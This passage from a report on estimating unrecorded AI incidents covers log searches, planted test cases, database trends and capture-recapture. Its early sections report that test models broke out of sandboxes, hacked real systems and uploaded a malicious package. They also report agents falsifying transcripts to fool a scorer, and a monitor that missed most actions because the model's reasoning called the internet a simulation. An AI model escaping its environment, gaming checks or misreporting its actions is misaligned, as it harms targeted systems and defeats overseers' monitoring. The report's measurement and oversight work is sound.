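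These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because hardly any ordinary conversations resemble the tests. In the tests, Claude had instructions to attack a target, worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run and lacked the safeguards of released models. Anthropic considers such intrusions unlikely in ordinary use, and found that a released model's safeguards against hacking would have blocked the three incidents from July.

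Anthropic also simulated software and data engineering tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its test environment. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded the malicious package, made a concrete attempt to get out in 59% of runs, which is some evidence that the tendency was not confined to hacking exercises. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, made no such attempts.

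A forecast for ordinary use would need separate estimates of how often a model meets such a situation and how often it then does something harmful. Anthropic has estimates only for the second. In a simulated version of the hacking tests, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. These figures are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the software that ran the simulation actively tried to provoke bad behaviour.

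### Logs left out and incidents overlooked

A search can fail because the relevant logs are not in it, or because the searchers go through the right logs and don't recognise what they contain. *Search coverage* is the share of incidents whose logs are included. *Detection sensitivity* is the share of those incidents that the search identifies. On average:

incidents found = incidents that happened × coverage × sensitivity

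Suppose two companies have each had ten incidents, and each has software that recognises 80% of the incidents it is given. One company searches 90% of its logs and finds about seven incidents. The other searches a random 5% and finds 0.4 on average, so about two times in three it finds none. As with systems A and B, the first company would look more dangerous because it was more careful.

Anthropic initially missed its fourth incident because its search of the logs was incomplete. To disclose quickly, the company had used an AI agent to search a very large volume of logs, and the agent missed a set of runs with internet access. Coverage had been much lower before July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.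 A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six.

Companies can check a search's coverage by listing every place their models run and comparing the list with the logs they have searched. The wider search achieved much of this coverage by including training environments, the logs of subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to hacking. Outside testers may hold further evidence. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's count of four does not include this incident.

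Sensitivity is harder to check, and a very large search can reduce it. Nobody can read 481 million transcripts, so Anthropic first screened them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2% of the total. The review could not catch incidents that the screening missed. If the screening caught 95% of incidents and the review caught 90% of those, the search would catch about 86% overall.

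The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring but only weak evidence of high sensitivity. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. The four are also not a fair sample of incidents, because Anthropic knew about them only through its earlier searches, and incidents that such searches tend to miss are less likely to be among them. For the same reason, it would be unsafe to use capture-recapture to estimate the number of unseen incidents from the overlap between these searches, because the simplest form of that method requires independent lists.

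"No others of similar or worse severity" also does not rule out lesser incidents. In late July, OpenAI similarly said it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion, but had identified four accounts on other services that its models used during that incident, and a few more from other tests. The count grows quickly under a looser definition. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of further cases, across all major AI companies, in which agents clearly violated the intentions of developers or users.

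Even a search that covers every log depends on the logs being accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts they evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. The observed falsifications were small, and where agents explained their reasons, they were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer rather than human investigators. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. A reviewer can guard against falsification by comparing transcripts with network records that the agent cannot change.

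### Planting known cases

The direct way to measure a search's sensitivity is to put known incidents into the logs and count how many the search finds. Someone other than the searchers should choose these incidents and keep them secret until the search is over. The incidents have to go in before the first screening, or the result will cover only the later stages.

Suppose a company plants 100 incident transcripts in its logs and a search finds 80 of them. The search's sensitivity is then about 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 87%. If the same search finds four real incidents, the best estimate of the total number of real incidents in those logs is 4/0.8, or five. The planted transcripts provide no information about logs outside the search, so the company has to check coverage separately.

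The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the planted cases resemble the real ones. For example, Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the three incidents from July. In the Mythos 5 case, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the real internet was a simulation. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

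The monitor did flag the incident involving an unreleased research model, but Anthropic says it would probably have missed that one too if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. Removing the reasoning from every transcript would therefore make some incidents easier to detect and others harder. Anthropic used different software for its wider search, but that search also relied on an AI model to judge transcripts and could have missed incidents for similar reasons.

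A company should therefore plant several kinds of case and measure the search's sensitivity to each. Suppose a search finds 48 of 50 planted cases in which the model describes the harm, and 20 of 50 in which the model explains it away. Its overall sensitivity is 68%, so if it also finds four real incidents, the estimated total is about six. But if three of those four are ones the model explained away, a better estimate is 1/0.96 + 3/0.4, or between eight and nine. Both estimates are rough with so few real incidents, but the second estimate accounts for the kind of incident the search tends to miss.

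Cases that a company has already studied make an easy test for its monitoring. OpenAI improved its monitoring of models' reasoning specifically to catch more behaviour like that in the Hugging Face incident. The monitor's good results on that same incident are useful for preventing a repeat, but they probably overstate how well it would do on something new.

### A lapse that lasted eleven months

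Retrospective reviews can also start from a missing safeguard instead of a suspected harm. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a safeguard lapse that affected 133 million contractor exchanges over eleven months. That figure measures exposure, and most or all of the exchanges may have been harmless, but reviewers at least know which logs to search.

A check of such logs that finds no harm can still miss many harmful exchanges, because the logs are so large. If reviewers read 3,000 exchanges chosen at random, found no harm and could be sure of recognising it, the rule of three would put the harm rate below about one in 1,000. Among 133 million exchanges, that would still allow for as many as 133,000 harmful ones.

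### How the explanations changed

Finding an incident does not establish its cause. On July 30 Anthropic described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the main fault lay in the test set-up rather than the models' dispositions. The company reasoned that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise because it believed they were simulated.

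By the end of August, Anthropic had attributed the incidents to alignment problems as well as poor operational security. In September it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, by explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness in pursuing their task. It acknowledged that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. Part of the new evidence came from rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with altered information. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but changed its actions little unless the evidence was unambiguous.

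The reruns also weakened a hopeful observation from July. Anthropic had noted that its newest, unreleased model stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real, and had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. When the company reran that model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time, so the original result had been lucky. Anthropic still sees improvement in its later models, but now bases this on repeated simulations, and warns that models which conclude they are in a simulation during these tests are correct.

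Accounts of the OpenAI case changed too. In July the company said the models had been fixated on solving the test and had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's August report, which called the incident a "warning shot", still named looking up solutions as a primary driver but added other causes, including the agents' persistence with seemingly impossible tasks and their tendency to adopt one another's goals.

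Independent investigators can correct a company's account only within the limits of their access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they concentrated on July 7 to 13, and earlier events in training were outside their scope. They could revise the size of a known incident much more easily than they could discover an unknown one. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a company's report can criticise its reasoning, but they have no way to find an incident that the company left out.

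METR's separate investigation of the four Claude incidents has broader terms. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight-week investigation, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. METR can use those transcripts to look for incidents that Anthropic's own searches missed.

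## Separating more harm from more use and more reporting

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. That is a rise of 55%. Because the expected number of records is exposure times harm rate times recording probability, the growth factors multiply in the same way:

growth in records = growth in exposure × growth in harm rate × growth in recording probability

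Suppose the recording probability stayed the same while the count rose 55% over the year. If AI use doubled, the harm rate fell by about 22%, since 1.55/2 is 0.78. If use grew by 20%, the harm rate rose by nearly 30%. The count is consistent with both cases, so determining whether AI is becoming more dangerous also requires estimates of use and the recording probability.

Even the 55% is provisional, because the database's totals for past years keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes. To compare years fairly, analysts can use each year's total as it stood at the same point, say three months after the year ended, or correct for incidents added late. If the database usually has 60% of a year's incidents by then, 90 records suggest an eventual total of about 150. The right correction depends on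 the type of harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean delay of 170 days for the database's self-driving incidents, but a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021.

### Asking a question that has an answer

Mengesha and colleagues propose a procedure for judging such trends from public data. The analyst first defines the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe (SORT), and so chooses the denominator before looking at any counts. For self-driving cars, the question becomes how many incidents with injury or property damage happen per calendar year for every million miles that autonomous vehicles drive on US public roads.

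The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources or, as a last resort, asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains. Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

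When exposure is growing, Mengesha and colleagues call a trend "escalating" if harm per exposure is also rising and "mitigating" if it is falling. When exposure is shrinking, the corresponding labels are "concentrating" and "receding". The labels describe only the direction of change, so a mitigating trend can still involve a large and growing number of victims.

Self-driving cars are a fairly easy case. The US regulator's data contain 537 matching incidents for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. The number of incidents nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 per million miles to about 5.5. The weak point is the 2025 mileage, which Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated from the published mileage of the largest operator, Waymo, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry (49% and 68%). Using either estimate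 alone puts the 2025 rate at roughly 4.4 or 7.5, both below 9.4.

There are a few documented wrongful arrests a year after mistaken face matches, but nobody systematically counts the face recognition searches that state and local police make, so Mengesha and colleagues abstained on this case. They also abstained on deepfake investment scams, because complaints to the FBI show how many people say they lost money but not how many scam attempts people saw.

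### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main case study falls between these extremes. It concerns the number of conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Nobody had published such a count for 2024 or 2025, so they built one from partial sources.

They first estimated exposure, calculating that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They based this on the number of ChatGPT users worldwide, the American share of them (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. They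 applied that percentage to every month and every company's chatbot, and estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

The harm estimate multiplies each month's relevant conversations by the estimated share of undesired responses. That share, based on the same company's test results, was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor |
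|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Harmful conversations rose by two thirds while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half, which makes the trend "mitigating". (The published paper has the last quotient upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of around 0.55 is right.)

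The two estimates are not independent, because harm is calculated as exposure multiplied by the share of undesired responses. Dividing harm by exposure gives that share back. The user numbers affect only how much weight each month gets in the yearly average. If use grew steadily through 2025, about 44% of the year's relevant conversations took place before August, 20% in August and September, and 36% later. The average share for the year is then 0.44 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.36 × 8%, or 33%. The finding that chatbots became safer therefore depends on one company's tests of its own models.

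Those tests used conversations chosen because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and OpenAI says the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably much too high. If the true rates were a tenth as high in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the trend would be the same.

The trend is also uncertain because measurements of the improvement differ. OpenAI estimates that undesired responses about self-harm fell by 65% as it introduced its improved GPT-5 model and other safeguards, which is close to the drop from 20% to 8%. But when clinicians compared that model with the older GPT-4o, they found only 52% fewer undesired answers, whereas a drop from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%. If the rate fell by 52% from August onwards, the average for 2025 would be about 43% instead of 33%, still below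 60%.

A larger doubt is whether one company's figures hold for all chatbots. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so other companies' chatbots matter more than they did. By May 2026 Google had released no comparable figures for Gemini. Companion services such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers, and their chatbots tend to agree with users. If ChatGPT accounted for 65% of the relevant conversations in 2025 and the other chatbots stayed at 60% undesired responses, the overall rate would again be about 43%. Even if every relevant conversation on the other services had produced an undesired response, the overall rate would be 57%. These estimates are reassuring only if the other services also started at 60%. If they were much safer than ChatGPT in 2024 and became worse, the overall rate could have risen.

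Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation to test how firm the classification was. They gave each harm estimate an uncertainty factor of 2, which means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate, and each exposure estimate a factor of 1.5. They then drew random values from these ranges and classified each draw. The resulting weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

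Under the published formulas, the harm rate falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and barely changes in the rest. Because the draws disagree about the direction, an adjustment then moves weight from both labels to "unclassifiable". The 58.6% is the weight left on "mitigating" after this adjustment, not the probability that the harm rate fell. It also depends on uncertainty factors that are rough judgements. With a factor of 4 for harm, the weight on "mitigating" would be only about 31%.

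### What the databases would have suggested

Mengesha and colleagues also searched two incident databases for the same harm. An analyst relying on those searches would have seen a far steeper rise.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| AIM, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| AIID, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 |
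| AIID, harms as counted by software | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |

Most of AIM's 77 entries were duplicates or trend stories. In AIID, the 12 entries for 2025 were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three trend stories. The harm count jumped mainly because of two of the trend stories. One covered an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Users were having such conversations before 2025, but the count rose sharply in the year OpenAI disclosed them.

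Removing duplicates and trend stories does not produce a reliable trend either. The remaining cases are mostly deaths and injuries, while the question was about bad responses, most of which never become news. Chance could explain a rise from one case in one year to three in the next.

### When reporting changes too

Mengesha and colleagues rely on stable biases cancelling out of a trend, but a bias can change even when the method of measurement stays the same. A database can keep the same editors, definitions and search terms while journalists become more interested in AI. In the made-up example below, media attention doubles the probability that an incident is recorded.

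| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Harms per 1,000 uses | 1 | 0.8 |
| Harms that happen | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Recording probability | 5% | 10% |
| Harms on record | 50 | 160 |
| Records per million uses | 50 | 80 |

The system became 20% safer per use, but records per use rose 60%. An analyst who correctly adjusted for the amount of use would still call the trend "escalating" when it was "mitigating".

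Abraham and colleagues tested how well news-based counts follow a more complete record. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. The researchers compared these collisions with the self-driving incidents in AIID, month by month, from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation was only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for a lag of up to six months did not produce a statistically significant correlation. The researchers also sorted the months in each record into phases such as "rapid expansion", and the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

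Part of this mismatch is due to small numbers. AIID had between zero and four incidents a month. If California averaged ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and AIID recorded a random tenth of them, the expected correlation between the two monthly counts would be below 0.5 even with a constant recording probability. The two records also cover different events, since AIID includes incidents in other states and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the recording probability changed, but it is a good reason not to read monthly news-based counts as a safety trend.

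One remedy is to adjust for media attention. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues measured this attention by the volume of Google searches for the word. But people also search more when there are more deepfakes, so the adjustment can remove some of the real growth in harm along with the growth in publicity. The researchers concluded that statistical models were not enough on their own and that experts who know how the systems are used should interpret the results.

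Reporting can also decline. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, compares the growth of incidents and use between 2023 and 2025. Its incident index, which averages entries in AIID, lawsuits, and what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about banned accounts and harmful content, grew 3.8-fold. Its usage index, which covers users, messages, computation and business spending, grew about 19-fold. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%.

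Trout and colleagues recognise that public attention may have inflated the AIID count. They also expect individual failures to attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, and suspect that this growing under-reporting "heavily dominates". If they are right, their own ratio exaggerates the improvement. Growing under-reporting is plausible but so far a guess. The only support they cite is from Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues, and neither group measured whether harms were becoming less likely to be recorded. Both show that the databases miss many harms, but missing a constant share would not affect the trend.

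An analyst who can't measure a change in reporting can still calculate how much under-reporting would have to grow to change the conclusion, and then judge whether that much growth is believable. Under-reporting could explain the whole decline only if a harm in 2025 were about a fifth as likely to enter the record as one in 2023. If the recording probability had halved, incidents per unit of use would still have fallen by about 60%.

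The ratio still fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two of the data series. That is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on any single series, but it can't rule out a bias that most of them share. The size of the decline varies greatly with the data. AIID's entries per dollar of business spending fell by 91% in two years, but spending is a poor measure of how many opportunities for harm there were. In the one comparison that used a single company's data for both parts of the ratio, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 and its daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. The true harm rate may have fallen further, because moderation counts rise when a company gets better at detecting abuse and include harms it prevented.

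### Why a list of failures cannot show causes

People search incident records for causes as well as trends. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes causal analysis of a single incident, which reconstructs what happened and why, from analysis across many incidents. A good investigation can establish why one system failed, but a tally of what many failures had in common is weaker evidence because it leaves out the occasions when nothing went wrong. For instance, Jiao and colleagues' study of 1,331 incidents involving children has no comparison group of children who used similar systems safely.

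Suppose 45 of 60 recorded chatbot incidents, or 75%, happened in sessions where the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. This suggests that memory is dangerous only if fewer than 75% of all sessions use it. If exactly 75% do, recorded incidents are equally frequent in sessions with and without memory, and if 90% do, they are less frequent in sessions with memory.

An analyst can use a case-control comparison to check whether a feature is more common in incidents than in ordinary sessions. The incidents are the cases, and a random sample of ordinary sessions serves as the controls.

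| | Incidents | Ordinary sessions |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 45 | 300 |
| Without memory | 15 | 300 |

The odds of memory are 45/15, or 3, among the incidents and 300/300, or 1, among the ordinary sessions, so the odds ratio is 3, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 5.5. When harms are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the harm rates, so sessions with memory would appear to go wrong about three times as often as those without.

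The method is useful for AI because it doesn't require the total number of sessions. The odds ratio is the same whether the 600 controls come from six million sessions or six billion, provided the sample is random and comes from the same systems and period as the incidents. However, the method can't measure how often harm occurs. Usually only the developer or deployer has the logs needed to draw such a sample.

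Selective reporting can produce the same odds ratio without any real effect. If memory made no difference, each kind of session might have 150 incidents. If 30% of the incidents with memory reached the record and only 10% of the others did, the record would again contain 45 and 15. In general, the observed odds ratio is the true one multiplied by the ratio of the two recording probabilities. Incidents with memory could easily be recorded more often, because a user who can show months of connected conversations has a better story for a journalist or a lawyer.

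Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. They found OpenAI linked to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet. A case-control study using these databases to test whether well-known companies' products cause more harm would partly measure how well known the companies are.

Even with perfect reporting, a third factor can create the association. Suppose long sessions go wrong more often and also use memory more often. The same 60 incidents and 600 ordinary sessions could divide as follows:

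| | Incidents with memory | Incidents without | Ordinary sessions with memory | Ordinary sessions without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long sessions | 42 | 6 | 210 | 30 | 1 |
| Short sessions | 3 | 9 | 90 | 270 | 1 |
| All sessions | 45 | 15 | 300 | 300 | 3 |

Among sessions of similar length, memory makes no difference. The overall odds ratio of 3 comes entirely from the mixture of long and short sessions. An analyst can discover this only by recording session length for both incidents and controls.

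Splitting the data this way does not remove a reporting bias. It is better to find cases by searching the logs of both kinds of session with the same method, so that press interest plays no part, although the search must recognise harm equally well in both. If only public reports are available, the analyst can compare the incidents with other recorded failures that memory could not have caused, such as billing errors by the same chatbot. If 150 of 200 recorded billing errors also came from users with memory switched on, their odds are 150/50, or 3, the same as for the incidents. The odds ratio between the two is then 1, which suggests that reporting or patterns of use, rather than memory, produced the original result. This comparison works only if memory increases the reporting of both kinds of failure equally, and a death would probably attract reporters in a way that a billing error would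 not.

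## Estimating the incidents that were never recorded

An analyst needs a rough estimate of how many incidents the record misses to correct a trend or a comparison for under-reporting. *Capture-recapture* estimates this number from the overlap between incomplete lists, and depends on strong assumptions about how the lists were compiled. A *multiplier* scales up a record using a smaller, better-measured sample, on the assumption that the sample resembles the rest. *Bounds* rely on the weakest assumptions and give the range of answers consistent with the known facts, but that range is often too wide to support a conclusion.

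### Capture-recapture

Ecologists use capture-recapture to count animals. They mark the fish they catch on one day, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. For incidents, two databases take the place of the two catches.

Suppose that N incidents happened. One database lists n₁ of them, another lists n₂, and m incidents are in both. If being in one database doesn't affect an incident's chance of being in the other, the second database should hold the same share of the first one's entries as it holds of all incidents:

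m / n₁ = n₂ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The Lincoln-Petersen estimator uses the overlap between two lists of incidents to estimate the total number. If lists of 200 and 500 incidents share 50 entries, the longer list contains a quarter of the shorter one. Its 500 entries should then be a quarter of all incidents, which makes the total 2,000. Together, the lists contain 650 different incidents, so an estimated 1,350 are on neither.

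The estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it doesn't exist when the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

The corrected estimate here is 1,974, with a 95% interval of about 1,530 to 2,410. The correction matters more for short lists. For two lists of 20 and 50 entries with 5 in common, it lowers the estimate from 200 to about 178.

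That interval accounts only for chance. At best, capture-recapture estimates the number of incidents that had some chance of being listed. Suppose another 2,000 incidents could never have reached either list because the victims were loan applicants who never learned that a model had misjudged them. The lists and their overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be 2,000, but the true number would be 4,000. Longer lists of the same kind would narrow the interval but leave the estimate near 2,000.

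Statisticians cannot remove this problem with a better model. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) explains that every such estimate needs an assumption about how the unlisted cases relate to the listed ones, and that the data cannot test this assumption. Two models can fit the lists equally well and give totals that differ by any amount. Analysts therefore have to use their knowledge of how the lists were compiled to defend the assumption. If no assumption is defensible, the paper advises against giving an estimate.

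### Databases that read the same news

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes that the entries in AIID, AIAAIC and AIM all come from public news reports. An incident found by one of these databases is therefore more likely than average to be in the others. This makes the overlap, m, too large, and because the estimate divides by m, the estimate is too low.

Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 incidents make the news. One database picks up 20% of those and the other picks up 50%, independently. The lists again have 200 and 500 entries, but they now share 100, so the estimate is 1,000. That is the right number of incidents in the news, but it leaves out the 1,000 that no journalist covered.

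The estimate falls further if both databases favour prominent stories. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 news stories are prominent. The first database records 60% of the prominent stories and 10% of the others, while the second records 90% and 40%. Their lists are as long as before, but they now share 140 incidents, so the estimate drops to 714.

Lists can also overlap too little. If one database covered only English-language news and another covered only Chinese-language news, they would share few incidents even if each had found nearly everything in its own language. The estimate would then be far too high.

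Research on deaths caused by the American police used a better pair of lists. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared the Guardian's database, compiled from news reports, with official death certificates for 2015. The researchers first removed the 60 of the Guardian's 1,146 cases that did not fit the narrower official definition, because both lists must count the same kind of event. This left 1,086 deaths on the Guardian's list and 523 on the official one, with 487 on both. They estimated a total of 1,166 deaths, including 44 on neither list.

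These lists are not fully independent either, because journalists and coroners both rely on information from the police. Feldman and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation assuming the strongest dependence that other researchers had reported for similar lists of homicides abroad, and the total rose only to 1,233. In a correction published later that month, they added that an earlier study, which had adjusted for dependence in older Justice Department data, estimated 1,250 deaths a year.

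The total changed so little because the Guardian had found nearly all the deaths. Dependence between two lists multiplies the estimated number of unlisted cases by an odds ratio, which is the odds of being on one list for cases that are on the other, divided by the odds for cases that aren't. The strongest dependence that Feldman and colleagues considered multiplied the estimate of unlisted deaths by about 2.5, from 44 to 111. In the example with 650 listed incidents, the same odds ratio would raise the estimate of unlisted incidents from 1,350 to about 3,400 and the estimated total from 2,000 to about 4,000. Capture-recapture is therefore most reliable when the lists are nearly complete, which AI incident databases are not.

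Feldman and colleagues also note that several news-based databases of police killings contain almost the same cases. Two lists of 1,000 deaths that share 980 would give an estimated total of about 1,020, no matter how many deaths the press had missed. A large overlap between AI incident databases would be equally weak evidence that they are complete.

### What a third list can repair

With a third list, an analyst can measure some of the dependence between lists instead of assuming there is none. The usual tool is a log-linear model, which describes the logarithm of the number of cases in each combination of lists as the sum of a baseline, a term for each list's size, and a term for each pair of lists that overlap more or less than chance would produce. Two lists provide three counts: cases on the first only, on the second only, and on both. Estimating the baseline and the two size terms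 uses all three, leaving none for estimating dependence. Three lists provide seven counts, which are enough to estimate the baseline, three size terms and three pairwise dependences.

The remaining assumption is that there is no three-way interaction, meaning that the dependence between any two lists is the same for cases on the third list as for cases off it. The number of cases on no list is then:

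(on all three × only on the first × only on the second × only on the third) ÷ (product of the three counts for cases on exactly two lists)

The example below uses the same two news databases as before, and its third list contains complaints to a regulator. Of the 2,000 incidents, 1,000 are in the news, and the regulator receives complaints about 200. In one version, every incident is equally likely to draw a complaint. In the other, people complain about 15% of the incidents in the news and 5% of the rest.

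| Where the incident is listed | Complaints unrelated to news | Complaints follow the news |
|---|---|---|
| All three lists | 10 | 15 |
| Both databases, no complaint | 90 | 85 |
| Smaller database and complaints | 10 | 15 |
| Larger database and complaints | 40 | 60 |
| Smaller database only | 90 | 85 |
| Larger database only | 360 | 340 |
| Complaints only | 140 | 110 |
| On no list, as estimated | 1,260 | 623 |
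| On no list, in fact | 1,260 | 1,290 |
| Estimated total | 2,000 | 1,333 |

The model recovers the true total when complaints are unrelated to the news, even though the two databases share all their sources, but it misses a third of the incidents when complaints follow the news. A third news database would have been even worse, because it would provide no information about incidents outside the news.

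Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, point out that standard log-linear models need at least some cases in every combination of lists, which is a problem when numbers are small. They add that these models cannot handle cases whose chances of being listed differ. Dropping some pairwise terms makes the estimate more stable, but Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues warn that the estimate can be badly biased if those terms belonged in the model.

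*Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) shows how much an estimate of unrecorded cases can depend on the choice of model. Among American military personnel, the recorded yearly rates of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, were 0.57 per 100,000 for those deployed to the Gulf War and 0.38 for the others, a ratio of 1.5. Adding the estimated missing cases raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44, and the ratio to 1.7, because the estimated share of missing cases was higher in the deployed group. But the 0.76 rate depends on an estimate of 53 cases among deployed personnel, while five other models applied to the same data gave between 40 and 45.

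### Matching errors

The overlap also depends on recognising when two records describe the same incident. If the analyst misses 10 of the 50 true matches in the first example, the estimate rises from 2,000 to 2,500. If the analyst instead finds all 50 but wrongly matches 10 pairs of different incidents, it falls to 1,667. If 100 of the longer list's 500 entries are duplicates of other entries in it, the estimate should be 1,600 instead of 2,000.

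Feldman and colleagues could not find death records for 95 of the people on the Guardian's list. They assumed that the official list had counted these deaths at the same rate as the others, so they added 43 of them to the overlap. If they had treated all 95 as missing from the official list, the overlap would have been 444 and the estimated total 1,279. This assumption changes the estimate more than the strongest dependence they considered.

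AI incidents are harder to match than deaths because they have no names or birth dates to identify them. Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that shared an article or an AIID number, then compared records with similar descriptions if their dates were within 45 days of each other. The dates two databases give for the same slow-moving harm can easily be further apart than that. Allmendinger and colleagues' instruction to keep doubtful records separate also causes true matches to be missed. Missed matches would raise a capture-recapture estimate, while the shared news sources would lower it, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

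### Has anyone tried this for AI?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of unrecorded AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues have collected much of the data needed for one, but their published totals do not show how many incidents AIM shares with the other two databases. Even with that number, researchers could at best estimate how many incidents reached the news.

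The closest work counts individual actions by AI agents. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system where the true number of actions was known. Theodoro interrupted two logs at the same time, one from the program that sent the agents' commands and the other from the server that received them. In 277 runs of 316 to 353 actions each, an estimate from these two logs was 54 actions too low on average, and its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 runs.

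Theodoro then added a different kind of evidence, the state in which the agents had left the system. The interval now contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was typically off by about four actions. Another 23 runs were left out because of technical faults. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. The result comes from a single test system, but like the example with complaints, it supports the conclusion that a list that misses incidents for different reasons is more useful than another list of the same kind.

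In simulations, Theodoro also found failures with no visible warning signs. When the logs were missing a fifth more of the actions that could not be inferred from the final state, the share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, though the intervals were barely wider. In one environment, matching records by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier reduced the share from 95% to 40%. A narrow interval is therefore not evidence that the assumptions hold.

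Even a correct count of incidents does not give the number of victims. Large incidents are more likely to be recorded, so the missing ones are probably smaller than average. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) accounts for this by estimating both the number of unrecorded incidents and the death toll of each. Analysts of AI incidents would need to do something similar, since one database entry may cover a single bad answer or thousands of wrongly accused families.

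### Multipliers from a better-measured sample

A multiplier is based on a setting where someone searched for incidents much more thoroughly than usual. If the ordinary record contains 5% of the events found in that search, each recorded event represents 20.

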